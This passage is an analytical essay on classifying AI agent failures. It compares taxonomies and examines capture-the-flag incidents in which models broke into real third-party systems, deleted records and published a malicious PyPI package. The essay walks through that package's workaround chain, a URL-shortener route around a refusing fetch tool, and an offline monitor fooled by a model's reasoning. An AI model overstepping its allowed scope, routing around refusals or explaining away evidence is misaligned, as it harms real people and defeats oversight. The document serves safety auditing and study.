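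OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released a top ten for agentic applications in December 2025. It sorts risks by type of weakness, such as Tool Misuse and Exploitation, Memory and Context Poisoning, and Rogue Agents. Microsoft's AI red team published a taxonomy of agent failure modes in April 2025. It first divides failures into security and safety, then separates those that are new with agents from those that older AI systems already had.

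*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, which sorts the ways teams of cooperating agents fail at ordinary tasks, with no attacker involved, into 14 failure modes. These fall under three headings: how the designers specified the system, how the agents worked together, and how they checked the result.

The police tip shows how much the starting question matters. The placements below are judgments, and another analyst could reasonably choose differently.

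| Scheme | Sorts first by | Where the police tip might go |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Attacker's goal | Nowhere, since nobody attacked the agent |
| Cisco | Attacker's objective | Nowhere among the technical threats, perhaps under harmful content |
| OWASP | Type of weakness | Tool Misuse and Exploitation |
| Microsoft | Security or safety | Misinterpretation of instructions (safety) or excessive agency (security) |
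| MAST | Source of a team's failure | A poor fit, since MAST describes teams |

Microsoft's scheme first divides failures into safety and security, and the tip could plausibly be either. It is a safety failure if the agent misread what its task allowed, and a security failure if the agent had more freedom than it should have. Both conditions seem true, and the choice would decide whether the tip appears in the safety team's statistics or the security team's.

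Chang and colleagues compare Cisco's framework with its rivals on seven dimensions, including content safety, supply chains and agents that use tools. Cisco's gets a "Yes" on all seven, while ATLAS gets one "Yes", two "Partial" and four "No". A company that picks the dimensions and grades its own scheme will tend to get this result. The "No" for ATLAS on agents and tools also looks too harsh, since ATLAS includes techniques for attacks on agents. The comparison is still a fair guide to scope, because ATLAS isn't meant to cover harmful content. But a scheme can cover every dimension and still leave analysts unsure which label to use.

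### How often raters agree

Agreement between raters is the obvious test of that, and MAST provides the clearest measurement. Cemri and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching labels and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two raters sort 100 incidents into "error" and "misconduct", each uses "error" 80% of the time, and they agree on 90 incidents. They would agree on 68% by chance ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$), so 90% agreement gives a kappa of only $(0.90 - 0.68)/0.32 \approx 0.69$.

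MAST's human raters reached a high kappa of 0.88 after discussing their disagreements and rewriting the definitions together. This shows that trained people can apply MAST consistently, but a newcomer with only the written definitions would probably do worse. A language model that applied the same labels agreed with the human ones at a kappa of 0.77.

Raters using MAST also have a relatively easy task. They can mostly see in the transcript whether an agent repeated a step or stopped too early, while a label such as "misaligned" depends on why the agent acted as it did. In the skills study by Wu and colleagues, people checked whether a skill had a capability but not whether its author meant harm. Schemes for classifying agent misconduct most need a measure of how well raters agree on an agent's reasons, which would be easy to collect. Anthropic has published the transcript of its most worrying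 incident, and several teams could label it separately and then compare their labels.

### One set of transcripts, two explanations

Anthropic changed its own labels for the break-ins within six weeks. All four incidents came from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve secret data from a fictional target. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left access open, and no prompt specified which systems the model could attack.

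| Model | What it did | How it treated its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and used login details from a computer that installed it | Repeatedly called them a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties | Decided it was on a replica of the internet, later realized it wasn't, and stopped |
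| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognized the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet examined this in depth |

On July 30, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions. The other is recklessness, in which it keeps trying to solve the task even when this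 could cause harm.

The actions in the transcripts were the same in July and September, and only the explanation changed. An auditor who had filed the incidents by action, rather than under "honest mistake", would not have had to reclassify them.

The new explanation also rests on better evidence. Anthropic resampled the transcripts by restarting a model from a chosen point, editing the information in front of it and checking whether it acted differently. Stronger evidence that the environment was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but it stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

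With these results, claims about motives can be checked instead of guessed at. Opus 4.7's failure was largely about scope, and a clear list of permitted targets would probably have prevented much of it. The same list might have helped less with Mythos 5, which already had reasons to stop and explained them away.

In another test, the researchers showed single tool results from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. These copies were much more likely than the original to recognize a real system. The model could evidently interpret the results, so the error came from something earlier in the long run. This is good evidence of bias, but it doesn't show whether the bias came from pressure to finish the task or simply from the accumulated text about a simulation.

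In one run, the internal research model stopped as soon as it realized that its target was real, but it continued the attack in most of the resampled runs. Classifying the model by the first run alone, as "recognized its mistake and stopped", would therefore make its behavior look considerably better than it was.

### What carries over from tracking attackers

Analysts of human attackers learned to examine the specific procedures within broad technique labels, and the same applies to analysts of AI agents. The label "working around a restriction" covers both using a URL shortener and using somebody else's access token. A fetch tool can block the first by resolving short links before it checks them, but this does nothing about the second. Chang and colleagues leave procedures out of their catalog because there are too many and they change too fast. That is sensible for a general framework,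 but an auditor of agents has less reason to omit them, since the transcript already contains the exact procedure.

The order of events matters even more than it does with malware, because a workaround needs at least two of them. Suppose an agent's log contains these steps:

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetch a long web address | Tool refuses |
| 2 | Ask a shortening service for a short link | Short link |
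| 3 | Fetch the short link | Page contents |

Office workers do step 2 every day, and step 3 is an ordinary fetch. Together they are a workaround only in relation to step 1.

The PyPI incident was a much longer chain of the same kind. Mythos 5 needed a PyPI account to publish a package, and an email address to open the account. It tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, so that it could register an address. When that failed, it found a free disposable email provider that PyPI had not blocked, opened an account and uploaded three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials that the model then used to enter a security vendor's database. Opening an email account and registering with PyPI are harmless on their own, and a reviewer who sampled single tool calls could easily have picked one of those steps.

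Reading sequences of actions brings back the base-rate problem. When a step fails, usually because a site is down, agents often try another way, so a rule that flags every "failure, then another route" would flag mostly harmless retries and few real workarounds. A company could limit the rule to steps where a system refused access or demanded payment, but it would still flag some agents that acted reasonably, such as by finding a free copy of a paywalled article or asking the user for a password.

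Searches of old transcripts have the same problem. If Claude had wrongly escalated one in 10,000 of the 9.2 million transcripts in the second stage of Anthropic's search, people would have had to read 920 false alarms to find the seven runs that made up the four incidents. Each of those runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even a single false alarm could take a while to dismiss.

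Emulation exercises showed that one test of one procedure proves little. This is a bigger problem with agents, because the same agent can behave differently on the same task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests of Mythos 5 that the UK's AI Security Institute ran with internet access deliberately left on. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, if runs are independent, a set of three runs would include no such actions about half the time ($(34/43)^3 \approx 0.49$), and a set of ten would include none about 10% of the time.

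Repeating a test helps only if the test includes the situation that causes the failure. Before the incidents, Anthropic had no test in which an exercise mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. It has since added one, but it expects that other gaps remain.

### Where an agent differs from an intruder

The developer of an agent can usually tell from its own records which model acted, but the model's name is less informative than it seems. In a simulated version of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, which was trained on a substantially different mix of tasks from later models.

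A model's name is therefore an artifact, much like a malware family's name, and the behavior behind it can change. If a product switches versions overnight, an incident log that records only "Claude" would show a sudden, unexplained improvement or decline. The auditor needs to know the exact version, the instructions, the available tools and the active safeguards, because the same model is in practice a different system when its cyber safeguards are switched off, as they were in all these exercises.

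Hostile intent is the larger difference. ATT&CK would describe much of what these models did quite accurately, since using stolen credentials is the same technique whoever does it. Its labels are misleading where they imply a purpose. When Opus 4.7 deleted records at a real company, the obvious label was Data Destruction, which belongs to the tactic of disrupting a victim's operations, but the model was trying to win an exercise. A manager who read a count of such labels would think AI agents were sabotaging companies and look for the wrong remedy.

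The opposite mistake is to treat everything without a villain as an accident, which is roughly what Anthropic did in July. It may be better to ask whose goal the action served:

| Whose goal | Example | Where to look for a remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider's | Text in a document hijacks the agent | Defenses against the outsider |
| The model's own | The agent alters records to protect another model | Training |
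| The user's or tester's, by unacceptable means | The PyPI package, the URL shorteners | Training, clearer limits |
| Nobody's | The agent deletes a file while confused about its task | Reliability, permissions |

ATLAS and Cisco's framework are strongest on the first row. Anthropic calls the second "agentic misalignment", in which a model pursues its own motivation against the user's instructions. Its case studies include agents that hid a code change or mislabeled a transcript. The four break-ins belong in the third row, because Anthropic found that the models never turned away from the exercise they had been given and found no attempts to evade oversight. The police tip seems to belong there too, but if Haiku had no idea that it was contacting the police, the tip would belong in the last row.

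Rerunning a task can help separate the last row from the others. In January 2026, Anthropic asked in *The Hot Mess of AI* whether AI systems will fail by systematically pursuing unintended goals or by taking nonsensical actions that further no goal. If an agent runs a task 20 times and goes wrong in the same direction each time, it is pursuing some goal. If it deletes a file in one run, loops in another and contacts a stranger in a third, confusion is more likely. This test can't separate the second row from the third, because an agent can pursue its own aim as consistently as its user's.

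Some failures are hard to classify even with the full record. The newer models in the simulated PyPI scenario took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was a simulation, and they were right. Those runs are failures if classified by action, but the reasoning behind them might be either a correct judgment about a harmless test or the same habit of explaining the evidence away, which happened to reach the truth this time. For this reason, Anthropic is cautious about how far the 30% figure applies to the real world.

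### Monitors that read reasoning and internal activity

An auditor of agents can read the model's written reasoning, which no threat analyst ever gets from a human intruder. It is valuable evidence but easy to over-trust. Anthropic checked whether several monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth:

| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| New live monitors that block actions | Caught these behaviors reliably |
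| Cyber classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Classifiers for dangerous autonomous actions in Claude Code | Would have blocked two |
| Offline monitors that read the model's reasoning | Would have missed Mythos 5 and caught the others |

The offline monitor missed the PyPI incident because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Anthropic's staff made the same mistake in July, for the same reason. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a live classifier that looks for an agent aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape it or unexpectedly getting internet access. These signs are harder to explain away. The classifier stops the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

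Catching known incidents is an easy test, as it was for Hortea and colleagues' signatures. A monitor that blocked everything would also have caught all three, so the comparison is hard to judge without false-alarm rates on ordinary work. The comparison does support checking an agent's action separately from its account of that action.

Written reasoning may also become less informative, because a model that needs fewer written steps leaves fewer to read, even if it is not hiding anything. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

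Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore works on monitors that inspect a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Translating activations into readable text has proved easier than fully explaining how a model works, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this. In the investigation of Mythos 5, similar methods produced evidence, too weak to settle the case, that some of what the model wrote was inconsistent with its internal state or more confident than it. Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.
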